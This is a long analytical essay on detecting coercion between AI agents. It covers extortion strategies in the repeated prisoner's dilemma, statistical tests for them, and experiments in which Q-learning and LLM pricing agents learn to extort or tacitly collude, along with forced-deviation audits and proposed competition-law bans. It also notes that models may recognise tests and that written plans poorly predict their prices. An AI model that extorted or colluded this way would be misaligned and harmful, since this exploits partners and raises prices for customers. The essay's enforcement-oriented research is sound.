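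Smith and colleagues' reviewers were open about threats when they refused and gave other reasons when they approved, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. An enforcer might learn more from targets by asking about threats separately from the reasons for a decision, and by promising not to penalise an agent for having given in. A reviewer could then report a threat without having to say that its own approval was improper. Nobody appears to have tested this on language-model agents, and it would be a natural addition to the experiment described above.

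Targets may also have reasons to invent threats. An agent could claim coercion to cancel a deal it regrets, to get a competitor suspended, or to excuse its own mistake to its owner. Some false reports would be sincere, as when an opponent in Payne's games mistook an accident for a deliberate escalation. If the enforcer keeps its own log, an agent can't make up a message, but it can provoke the other side into saying something harsh and then report only that. The log helps little with a tacit threat, where the enforcer has only the agents' conflicting accounts.

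Rewards for reporting would lead agents to report more real threats and also more made-up ones. Penalties for false reports would reduce both, and would most discourage reports of faint threats. In the earlier example, Bob does better to pay a $100 demand if he thinks there is more than a 1% chance that Alice will ruin him. To report this honestly, he would have to say he was almost sure she would do nothing. No enforcer could convict Alice on that, and Bob would risk a penalty by reporting it.

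Agents can use a complaints procedure itself to coerce each other. In the scheduling experiment, Smith and colleagues gave the attacker two tools, one of which was a misconduct report to the body that administers the organisation's agents. A report could lead to the other assistant's suspension. If an enforcer suspends agents based on complaints alone, any agent can threaten another with a complaint.

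## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, read from the moves alone

If agents send each other no messages, a classifier has nothing to read, but an enforcer may still have a full record of what the agents did. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a good setting for studying how much such a record can prove, because the game is simple enough to write out an agent's whole policy and compare it with the part that shows up in play.

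In each round, Alice and Bob simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Over many rounds, a player can make its next move depend on the other's last one, and cooperating may then earn more points than defecting.

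The simplest conditional strategies depend only on the last round. Apart from the opening move, four probabilities describe such a strategy completely, one for cooperating after each possible outcome. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is one example. If Alice uses such a strategy, a longer memory won't help Bob. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves that whatever strategy Bob uses, some strategy that depends only on the last round would produce the same scores.

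### How Alice can fix the ratio of the scores

Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division of the points on the other player. Press and Dyson found a family of strategies that can. They called them zero-determinant strategies, because each one makes a certain determinant in the mathematics equal zero. By choosing her four probabilities suitably, Alice can impose a linear relation on the two players' long-run average scores, whatever Bob does. One version sets Bob's average at any value Alice likes between 1 and 3. In the extortionate version,

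Alice's average − 1 = χ × (Bob's average − 1).

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, also called the punishment payoff, so each side of the equation measures a surplus over that payoff. An extortionate strategy has an extortion factor χ (chi) greater than 1. If χ equals 1, the two surpluses are equal and the strategy is fair, as tit-for-tat is.

Press and Dyson give an example with χ = 3:

| Last round | Points (Alice, Bob) | Alice's surplus − 3 × Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
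|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only Bob defected | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Alice defected | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a proof that needs no determinants. In this example, each number in the third column, divided by 26, is the change in Alice's chance of cooperating from that round to the next. After mutual cooperation, for instance, her chance falls by 4/26, from 1 (she has just cooperated) to 11/13. After she alone defects, it rises from 0 to 7/26. Because her chance of cooperating must stay between 0 and 1, these changes average out to zero over a long game. The third column therefore averages zero too, which means that Alice's average surplus is three times Bob's, whatever strategy Bob uses.

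Bob can still decide how large the surpluses are. If he always defects, the game settles into mutual defection and both players average 1. If he always cooperates, both get their highest possible scores under Alice's rule. Press and Dyson simulated a Bob who changes his strategy in small steps, each of which raises his own score, against an Alice with χ = 5. He ended up giving Alice her maximum in every run, although they have no proof that this always happens. Bob could instead refuse to cooperate in the hope that Alice will settle for less. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, he only loses points by resisting. Alice is also limited in what she can demand, because as χ grows, Bob's best score falls towards 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate.

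Here too, whether Alice is making a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, Bob loses nothing by refusing, so she is making an offer. If it is mutual cooperation, he loses 2 points a round by refusing, so she is making a threat. Press and Dyson's word "extortion" fits the cooperation baseline, but their equation measures surplus from the defection baseline.

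### A victim who always cooperates

Suppose that Bob gives in completely and cooperates in every round. Only two of the four outcomes can then occur, mutual cooperation and Alice defecting alone. Let *a* be the share of rounds in which Alice cooperates. In the long run,

*a* = (11/13) × *a* + (7/26) × (1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 7/11.

Alice averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points a round. Bob averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, the three-to-one ratio that Alice's strategy guarantees.

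Alice's responses to a defection by Bob are the 1/2 in the second row of the table and the 0 in the fourth. These responses make defecting a bad idea for him, but because he never defects, they never appear in the record, however long the game runs.

The record shows that Alice takes advantage of Bob, since she defects in 4 rounds out of 11 against a partner who never does, but it can't show that she is threatening him. Another player, Carol, might ignore her partner's moves and cooperate with probability 11/13 if she cooperated last time and 7/26 if she didn't. Against a Bob who always cooperates, Carol's moves would follow the same pattern as Alice's and produce the same scores. But if Bob started to defect in every round, his average would rise from 1.91 to 39/11, or about 3.55, against Carol and fall to 1 against Alice. So cooperating is the best Bob can do against Alice but a mistake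 against Carol.

An enforcer with records of many partners could do better, even from the scores alone, because some partners will cooperate less than others. If they are playing Alice, their scores and hers rise and fall together, and she gains three points for each point they gain. If they are playing Carol, the partners who cooperate less earn more, and she earns less. This comparison works only if some partners don't fully give in. If they all do, every pair of scores is 3.73 and 1.91, and the enforcer can't see how her score changes with theirs.

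### Estimating the policy from a record of play

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for extortion that uses only the history of moves. It works on any player, including one with a long memory or no explicit probabilities.

Knight and colleagues first sort the rounds by outcome and count how often the suspect cooperated in the round after each one, which gives four estimated probabilities. If an outcome never occurred, they use the suspect's overall rate of cooperation instead. They then use least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to data, to find the extortion formula closest to these four numbers. The fit produces an estimate of χ and a squared error, which measures how far the suspect's behaviour is from the formula. A suspect looks extortionate if χ is above 1 and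 the squared error is small, though they leave open how small it has to be.

A 20-round game between a known extortioner with χ = 2 and a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting illustrates the first step. The extortioner's true probabilities are 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. The estimates from its moves are 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4, which look quite different and don't satisfy the formula exactly. The remaining steps give a χ of about 1.94 and a squared error of about 0.04, so even this short record yields an estimate close to the true χ. The partner's alternation helps a lot, because it lets all four outcomes occur.

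The test needs both of its conditions. A player who always defects has a squared error of only 0.059, but its estimated χ is −2.9, so it isn't extorting its opponent. In longer matches, Knight and colleagues recovered the extortion factors of known extortioners almost exactly. For example, they measured 3.0022 for a strategy designed with χ = 3 and 3.9998 for one designed with χ = 4.

They then ran a tournament among 204 strategies from the Axelrod library, a public collection of programs for playing this game. Three of its known extortioners beat their opponents in about 86% of matches but ranked only 200th to 202nd by total score, because they spent about two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. Adami and Hintze (2013) had already explained part of this in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. Extortioners never cooperate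 after mutual defection, so when two of them meet, they get stuck defecting and earn 1 point each per round.

The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with other strong players and extorted a number of the weaker ones. No one programmed them to do this. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes how such strategies were produced by automated training to perform well against more than 170 opponents. The top strategy's squared error averaged 1.06 across all its opponents, which does not suggest extortion. An enforcer who pooled an agent's dealings with everyone could therefore miss selective extortion, and would do better to test each relationship separately.

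The number of rounds the test needs depends on which strategies are playing. Knight and colleagues found that about 10 rounds were enough to recognise that the top strategy was not zero-determinant. One of the extortioners was also recognisable early. Another zero-determinant strategy took about 10 rounds to recognise against one opponent and longer against a different one. They conclude that some cases may need many interactions.

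Extra rounds help an enforcer estimate Alice's responses only if they include the outcomes she responds to. It takes roughly 100 observations to estimate a probability near 1/2 to within 10 percentage points. Suppose Bob cooperates with Alice except for one accidental defection every 100 rounds. She cooperates in about 64% of rounds, so Bob alone defects about once in 157 rounds, and the enforcer would need around 15,000 rounds to estimate how she responds to that outcome. Knight and colleagues suggest measuring strategies in a sufficiently noisy environment, where players' moves sometimes go wrong. An enforcer could also force Bob to defect. Researchers have tried forced deviations of this kind on pricing agents.

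When extortion has worked completely, Bob never defects, and filling the gaps with Alice's overall cooperation rate then makes her look less extortionate than she is. Her two unseen responses are 1/2 and 0, but the test would enter 7/11 for both. That gives a squared error of about 0.41 and a χ of about 2.4, whereas her actual policy has an error of exactly zero and a χ of 3. Almost all of the error comes from the response to mutual defection, where the test assumes she would often cooperate but she never would.

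### A grudge that nobody provokes

Alice's strategy at least produces unequal scores. The Axelrod library also includes Grudger, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever, and Cooperator, which always cooperates. If each plays a partner who always cooperates, both players cooperate and score 3 points each in every round. Because the two records are identical, no statistical method can use them to tell Grudger from Cooperator.

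The test gives both Cooperator and Grudger the score of an unconditional cooperator, with χ = 0.063 and a squared error of 1.235. Their moves provide evidence for only one of the four probabilities, so the test sets the other three to 1, the overall rate of cooperation. That is correct for Cooperator, but Grudger's true probabilities in those three cases are all 0. If the enforcer could use them, the formula would give χ = 16 and a squared error of about 0.24. That error is still too large to call Grudger an extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense, and Grudger takes no more than an equal share from a partner who cooperates. But its policy includes a severe punishment that Cooperator's lacks, and only off-path behaviour would show it.

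Records like this are common. The median χ is 0.062, the value that unbroken cooperation produces, for tit-for-tat and for most of the high-scoring strategies that Knight and colleagues list. Some of these strategies would punish a defection severely, some would forgive it, and some might not react at all.

An enforcer may not mind missing a Grudger, since a threat that only keeps both sides cooperating does no obvious harm. But a player could use the same kind of unspoken threat to enforce worse terms, and it would be just as hard to detect. For example, a player might already have the larger share of some resource and be ready to ruin anyone who questioned it.

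### People who refuse to be extorted

Human victims have been less compliant than Bob is in the theory. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Thirty faced one of two extortionate programs. The other thirty faced a generous program, which gave them a similar financial incentive to cooperate but let them earn at least as much as it did. The harsher extortionate program had χ = 3, as in the worked example, but answered every defection with a defection.

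The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts. In the χ = 3 condition, the program averaged €0.192 a round and the students about €0.13. But if the students had cooperated fully, the program would have made about €0.37 a round. The students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

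Refusing cost the students money. Against the χ = 3 program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about €0.011 less a round and reduced the program's earnings by about €0.029. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski doubt that the students refused only because they had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. The students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

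The students' resistance also produced evidence, because the records of these games show how the program punished them for defecting. The students may not have understood what their partner was doing. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski point out that no single selfish move gives an extortioner away, and that its strategy looks like ordinary conditional cooperation with a slight bias. An agent that cared only about its own score would have learned to give in, leaving the enforcer with much less evidence.

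Later experiments suggest that people's resistance has limits. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that extortion can come out ahead. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people do try to extort one another when they play each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

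Rewards from outside the game can also sustain extortion. In Becks and Milinski's *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), some players could win a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner. The extortionate players earned less in the game itself than generous players did in a version without the bonus, and their partners often retaliated by defecting. The extortionate players still did not become more cooperative, and the bonus more than made up for their losses. This gives an enforcer reason to check how an agent's owner rewards it, because an agent rewarded for beating a competitor could profit from extortion that looks like a losing strategy in the record of play.

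### Agents that learn to extort

Language models don't seem to use extortion by default. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested them against 240 classical strategies and found that they were nice (they did not defect first), retaliated when provoked, and were generous. Training for high scores doesn't always lead to extortion either. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025), it produced a reciprocal strategy based on the previous two rounds.

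Extortion appears when an agent trains against a partner that adapts to it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained a small sequence model (the general type of network behind language models) against a wide range of fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent within a single game and adjust its play. They then froze this model and trained a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own points. Without being told to make threats or shown Press and Dyson's formula, the new agent learned to extort the frozen model by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

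Weis and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. The same thing happened when agents trained from the start against a mixture of learners and fixed strategies. But agents that trained only against another learner, or that received information about who their opponent was, ended up defecting. If Weis and colleagues are right, the pressure to extort produced the cooperation. An enforcer who saw only the final games would see two agents cooperating, but no evidence of how they came to do so.

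Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, produced exploitation with an actual language model, though a small one with about 2 billion parameters. Two copies that learned independently ended up in mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round. The researchers then turned one copy into a "shaper", which received a running count of past outcomes and learned to influence its opponent's training. The opponent updated after every 20-round game, and the shaper after every five games. The shaper steered its opponent into a way of playing that the shaper could exploit.

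This kind of influence is harder to detect with Knight and colleagues' test, because the shaper can change its behaviour from one game to the next as its opponent learns. Four probabilities averaged over the whole record would obscure those changes. An enforcer would probably need the games in order and the times when each agent was updated.

The update times could themselves be useful evidence. The shaper changed more slowly than its victim, although in Weis and colleagues' experiment the victim's weights were fixed while it faced a new agent, and it adapted quickly only within each game. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also found an advantage to adapting slowly in simulated evolution between two populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live in it. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. So an enforcer with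 limited resources might start with agents that rarely change their strategy and deal mostly with partners that adapt quickly. A slow update schedule doesn't prove extortion by itself, since a developer may simply prefer a stable product, but it can help the enforcer choose which partners to ask to defect.

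## Pricing agents that punish undercutting without saying so

Sellers who keep prices high are in much the same position as Alice and Bob in the prisoner's dilemma. They all earn more if they all charge a high price, but any one of them could earn more for a while by undercutting the others. An unspoken threat of a price war can deter undercutting, and if it works, an observer sees only high, steady prices. Economists who study pricing software have already run the experiment an enforcer would want, by making one agent defect and recording how the other responded.

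*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear evidence that pricing programs can learn on their own to punish undercutting.

### Learning to charge more

Their agents used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. The number in each cell estimates how much profit the agent will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation. After each period the agent updates the cell it has just used:

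new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × best value in the new situation).

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old (0.15 in the main experiment), and δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's (0.95). The agent usually charges the price with the highest value in its current row. Sometimes, but less often over time, it picks a price at random to learn about prices it would otherwise never try.

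Two such agents sold similar products in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make, and customers could buy either product or neither, depending on the prices. If each seller charged the best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, and earn 0.223 per period. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 per period on each. The agents could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. They remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations (15 × 15). Each agent's table had a cell for every price in every situation, or 3,375 cells.

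The agents could not exchange messages, had no information about demand and were not instructed to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues let each pair play until neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 periods to several million. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

Profit gain is measured on a scale where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and amount of experimentation tested, and 85% in the one examined most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

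Calvano and colleagues checked whether the high prices were just a result of poor learning by removing the conditions that make punishment possible. Agents with no memory can't respond to a price cut, and their profits were only modestly above the competitive level. Punishment also does little to deter agents that put little weight on the future. With δ at 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain was only 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to 12 points of that.

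### Forcing one agent to cut its price

These comparisons suggest that punishment matters, but they don't show it happening. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced a deviation. They let a pair of agents settle, then made one charge less for a single period while the other kept following its own table. From the next period the first agent went back to its table too, and the researchers recorded both prices until they settled again. They then compared the first agent's discounted profits with what it would have earned without the cut.

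Suppose both agents settled at 1.78, the most common price among pairs that ended up charging the same amount. The prices below come from the experiment, and the profits follow from the market's demand formula.

| Period | Forced agent's price | Rival's price | Forced agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| Next period | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | 0.249 |
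| Usually 5 to 7 periods later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |

The agent forced to cut its price gains 0.032 in that period, loses 0.074 in the next, and keeps losing money while prices climb back. The cut lowers its long-run discounted profits by 3% to 4%. Across all the pairs, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

The return to 1.78 is as important as the drop. A competitive seller that expected its rival to stay at 1.58 would charge about 1.52, so a response of 1.54 doesn't look like punishment by itself. But two competitive sellers would keep adjusting until both charged 1.47 and then stay there, whereas these agents went back up. The agents also responded to small cuts more sharply than a competitive seller would. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, they again dropped to around 1.54, while a competitive seller would have charged about 1.59.

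The examiner has to find a price cut that is profitable at first and becomes unprofitable because of how rivals respond. A loss alone doesn't show punishment, because sellers who already charge the competitive price also lose money if they cut it.

Market data can't provide this evidence once the agents have settled. In about 64% of sessions both agents ended up charging a constant price, so each used only one of the 225 rows in its table. The row for "I charged 1.78 and my rival charged 1.58" determines whether undercutting is profitable, but the agents never use it again. The same problem arises with Grudger and Cooperator, whose records are identical as long as nobody defects.

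Calvano and colleagues had complete copies of the tables and could have relied on them alone, but they found them hard to summarise because the agents' responses varied a great deal between sessions and the averages showed no recognisable pattern. So an enforcer who obtains an agent's whole policy may still want to force a deviation, if only to know which entries to look at.

### What the examiner needs

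The examiner needs a copy of the agent as it was when it set the suspicious prices, and a copy of its partner. When Calvano and colleagues moved trained agents to new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before it began to recover. An examiner who tested one agent against an unfamiliar partner could see that low figure and wrongly clear the pair. Running the test on live agents would avoid this problem but cost their owners money, and the agents might learn from it.

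The simulated market also has to resemble the real one, because its details affect how severely agents punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in close replicas of the industry. In their own simulations, when another seller entered and left the market at random, punishments became mild enough that a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. They had not yet tested lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would give it an innocent reason to cut its price and leave its rival unsure whether to respond. A replica also helps only if the agent behaves there as it does in the market, and some models can recognise tests.

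The result of a test also depends on which deviation the tester forces. Calvano and colleagues tried every possible price cut, as well as cuts that lasted five periods. This was feasible because their agents had only 15 prices to choose from and a memory of one period. An agent with a longer memory might tolerate two cuts and retaliate after the third. Sellers can also collude by dividing up customers or territory, in which case a price cut is the wrong deviation to force. If a test provokes no punishment, it rules out only the kinds of punishment that the forced deviations could have triggered.

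### Punishment or unfinished learning?

Sceptics of earlier pricing simulations, such as Schwalbe, argued that high prices don't prove collusion unless a scheme of reward and punishment supports them. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs summarises their case, including their view that real collusion without communication is daunting. The forced deviation was designed to meet this objection, but a harder one remains: the response to a price cut may be an artefact of incomplete learning, something the agents do in unfamiliar situations for no good reason.

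Some of the evidence for this objection comes from Calvano and colleagues' own results. In about half of the sessions in their main experiment, at least one agent's strategy was not a best response to the other's, even in the situations that actually arose. The agents almost never played best responses across all possible situations. When the researchers reduced δ below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, although punishment should have mattered even less. They attribute this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. In the session they chart in most detail, the agents moved towards low prices after any departure from the settled pair of prices, even when both prices had gone up, and then climbed back. A price rise takes no customers from the rival, so a price war in response looks more like a general reset than a deterrent.

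The way the agents learn makes such artefacts likely. They learn what to do off the path mainly by experimenting, and most experiments happen early. With the main experiment's settings, about half of the visits to a cell that come purely from random choices fall within the first 58,000 periods, when each agent still chooses at random about 80% of the time or more. The values in rarely used cells may therefore reflect the opponent's early behaviour rather than its later strategy. Situations that follow a price cut by one agent come up more often, since only that agent has to experiment, so their values should be more reliable.

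Other researchers have found that the high prices depend on how the agents learn. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which small changes, such as a different rule for experimenting, altered the outcome. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also found that prices can change substantially if Q-learning agents are told that lower prices sell more. A real seller would almost certainly know this, so some of the high prices in such simulations may occur because the agents do not.

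Calvano and colleagues have good replies. Many pairs fell short of best responses, but they gave up only about 0.2% of their profits on average. Settings that produced harsher punishments also produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. The forced agent cut its own price in the period after the deviation even though its rival's last price was still high, as if it expected retaliation. After a small cut, both agents dropped below the forced price, which would not be expected if the system were just drifting back to its resting point.

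I think the responses are real punishments in the sense that matters most to an enforcer, because they make undercutting unprofitable and the other agent sets its prices accordingly. It is much less clear whether the punishing agent learned its response in order to deter anyone. A ban that required proof of that purpose would probably fail against these agents.

### Language models that write about price wars

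Q-learning agents are unlikely to run many real shops because they need long, costly training and competitors can exploit them. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent received its costs, a maximum price, and up to 100 periods of both agents' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

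Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies, and neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. P1 also told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". P2 instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

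In 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. P1 agents charged more than P2 agents, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to monopoly profits. P2 agents charged about 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 per firm, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Sales in this version are 100 times larger, so profits are too. The difference between P1 and P2 agents doesn't seem to come from what they knew, because agents with either prompt said yes every time they were asked whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more.

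Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' plans. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They compared each of the 239 with examples about avoiding a price war and about starting one, using a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. By this measure, 221 were about avoiding a price war. P1 agents wrote 60% of these 221 sentences, but only 49% of all the sentences.

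That is about one sentence in 400, and a sentence in a plan may have no effect on the price. So Fish and colleagues tested the effect. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the original ones. The increase was larger for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020), perhaps because P1 agents were already avoiding price wars without writing about it. Erasing the insights could have affected prices, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because plans about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038 under the same procedure.

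### A target without a threatener

These results show that concern about a price war can raise an agent's prices, but they don't show that the other agent had threatened one. Neither agent had sent a message or could read the other's plans.

The prices show little sign of a severe threat either. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both agents' prices in the previous period. If the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.01 lower, and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. By contrast, the Q-learning agents responded to a cut of 0.20 with a cut of about 0.24. Fish and colleagues describe the language models' pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, and note that P1 agents responded more strongly and for longer. But a response this small would do little to deter undercutting. When they paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, the P2 agent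 charged less and earned more than its partner.

These estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a much stronger response. Fish and colleagues changed an agent's own plan but didn't force a cut in its competitor's price, so their experiment can't show whether it would. Their method of resetting a run would make this easy to test. An examiner could cut one price, run the next 20 periods many times, and see whether the price war in the plans occurs.

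If it doesn't, the agents have kept prices high because of a threat that nobody made. In the earlier example, Bob could make the same mistake by paying Alice because she happened to own a button. Here both sellers may be making it, and customers pay the higher prices. An enforcer who read one agent's plans would find that it worried about being punished. But if the enforcer used those plans as evidence against the other agent, that agent would be punished for an idea the first may have picked up in training. Fish and colleagues say that what causes this worry in a model's training is still an open question.

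Instructions meant to weaken the threat of punishment can backfire. Fish and colleagues changed the P2 prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make future punishment matter less. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Asking the model directly doesn't help either. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

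### Newer models and mixed markets

The high prices have persisted in newer models, at least between identical agents. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79 and its average profit 27.2, clearly above the competitive level but further from monopoly profits than GPT-4's results. They report the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models. Even the one whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions kept prices above the competitive level, so written plans are an uncertain guide to what an agent will do.

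Keppo and colleagues found that the effect often weakens when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1 agents and varied how far ahead each was told to plan, what data it received, and what kind of program it faced.

| Sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiments | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
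| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Much of this is what we would expect if an implicit threat kept prices high. A short-sighted seller cares little about future punishment, and a seller without data on its competitor's past prices can't reliably tell when to punish. The results for patience conflict with those of Fish and colleagues, whose agents charged the same after being told to prefer early profits. The two studies used different models and wording, and telling an agent to plan for a short period may work better than telling it to discount the future. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

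Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The paper also cites work on Amazon sellers whose repricing patterns are consistent with tacit collusion. Such patterns fit the idea that two programs learned to punish each other, but nobody could test this by resetting the market and forcing a price cut.

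Keppo and colleagues argue that language models are so opaque that measuring outcomes is currently the only feasible way to diagnose collusion. That seems too pessimistic, because a forced deviation requires only the ability to run a model again from the same point, not an understanding of how it works inside.

### Harrington's ban on rules that punish

Competition law offers the closest thing to a draft ban on tacit threats. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from it. On this definition, high prices are a result of collusion rather than collusion itself, and they could also result from something else, such as a government price floor.

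American law prohibits agreements to limit competition, not collusion in this sense, and courts usually look for some overt act of communication between the firms. Harrington argues that sellers who independently adopt learning programs have made no such agreement, even if the programs end up colluding. The managers may not have foreseen the collusion, and he doubts that a court would accept that two programs had reached a mutual understanding.

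He thinks courts look for communication because, when people set prices, the plan to punish exists only in their heads, and judges would have to guess at it from the prices. When an algorithm sets prices, the plan is in principle observable. He therefore proposes an outright ban on certain pricing algorithms, or on algorithms with certain properties, that support prices above the competitive level. An investigator could prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding the algorithm data and recording the prices it sets. For learning programs, he expects that the code will usually reveal too little and that investigators will need to run tests. A forced deviation is one such test.

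Harrington illustrates the ban with two sellers who can each charge only a high or a low price and remember only the last period. There, the law could forbid an algorithm from basing its price on its rival's past prices. A seller could still charge the high price, but it could no longer punish its rival for charging the low one. He doesn't recommend this rule for real markets, where honest sellers have good reasons to respond to each other. The Q-learning agents show why, since their first response to a large price cut was almost the same as a competitive seller's, and only their later prices distinguished them from one.

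To compare possible definitions of the banned set, Harrington uses a ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance that a collusive algorithm is judged to be banned ÷ chance that a competitive algorithm is judged to be banned.

For example, if a test caught 90% of collusive algorithms and wrongly flagged 10% of competitive ones, the ratio of these rates would be 9. As with the classifier for threats, most flags would still be wrong if collusive algorithms were rare. Nobody has measured this ratio for real pricing software. The experiments of Calvano and colleagues suggest that a test that forces a deviation could detect most collusive pairs of the kind they studied, but a court would also need to know how often the test would flag honest sellers in a noisy market.

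Harrington's proposal is attractive as a model for banning threats because it doesn't depend on finding a message or showing what an agent or its owner intended. It also includes a baseline, since it bans punishment only where the punishment supports prices above the competitive level, which an economist with good data on costs and demand can estimate.

The baseline also shows how collusion differs from extortion. In the worked example, prices stayed above the competitive level even during the price war, so the punished seller still did better than it would have under competition. The other seller's policy looks like a threat if the baseline is the high price the punished seller is losing, but more like an offer to share in high profits if the baseline is competition. Only the customers are clearly worse off, and nobody threatened them. Anyone writing a ban on threats between agents would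 have to specify whether it protects such outsiders, because neither seller has much reason to complain.

The proposal could also miss the language-model sellers. If two agents charge nearly the monopoly price because each has written itself a warning about price wars, but neither would start one, a forced price cut will provoke no punishment. Both agents would pass the test and could keep charging that price.

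## Pricing audits that look only at results

An enforcer would have to judge prices themselves to catch sellers that keep them high for fear of an imaginary price war. Competition lawyers have argued since the 1960s about whether the law should do this, and computer scientists have recently designed an audit that comes close to doing it. The audit is the most developed form of outcome-based enforcement, so its strengths and problems help show whether an enforcer could find threats the same way.

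### The dispute over parallel prices

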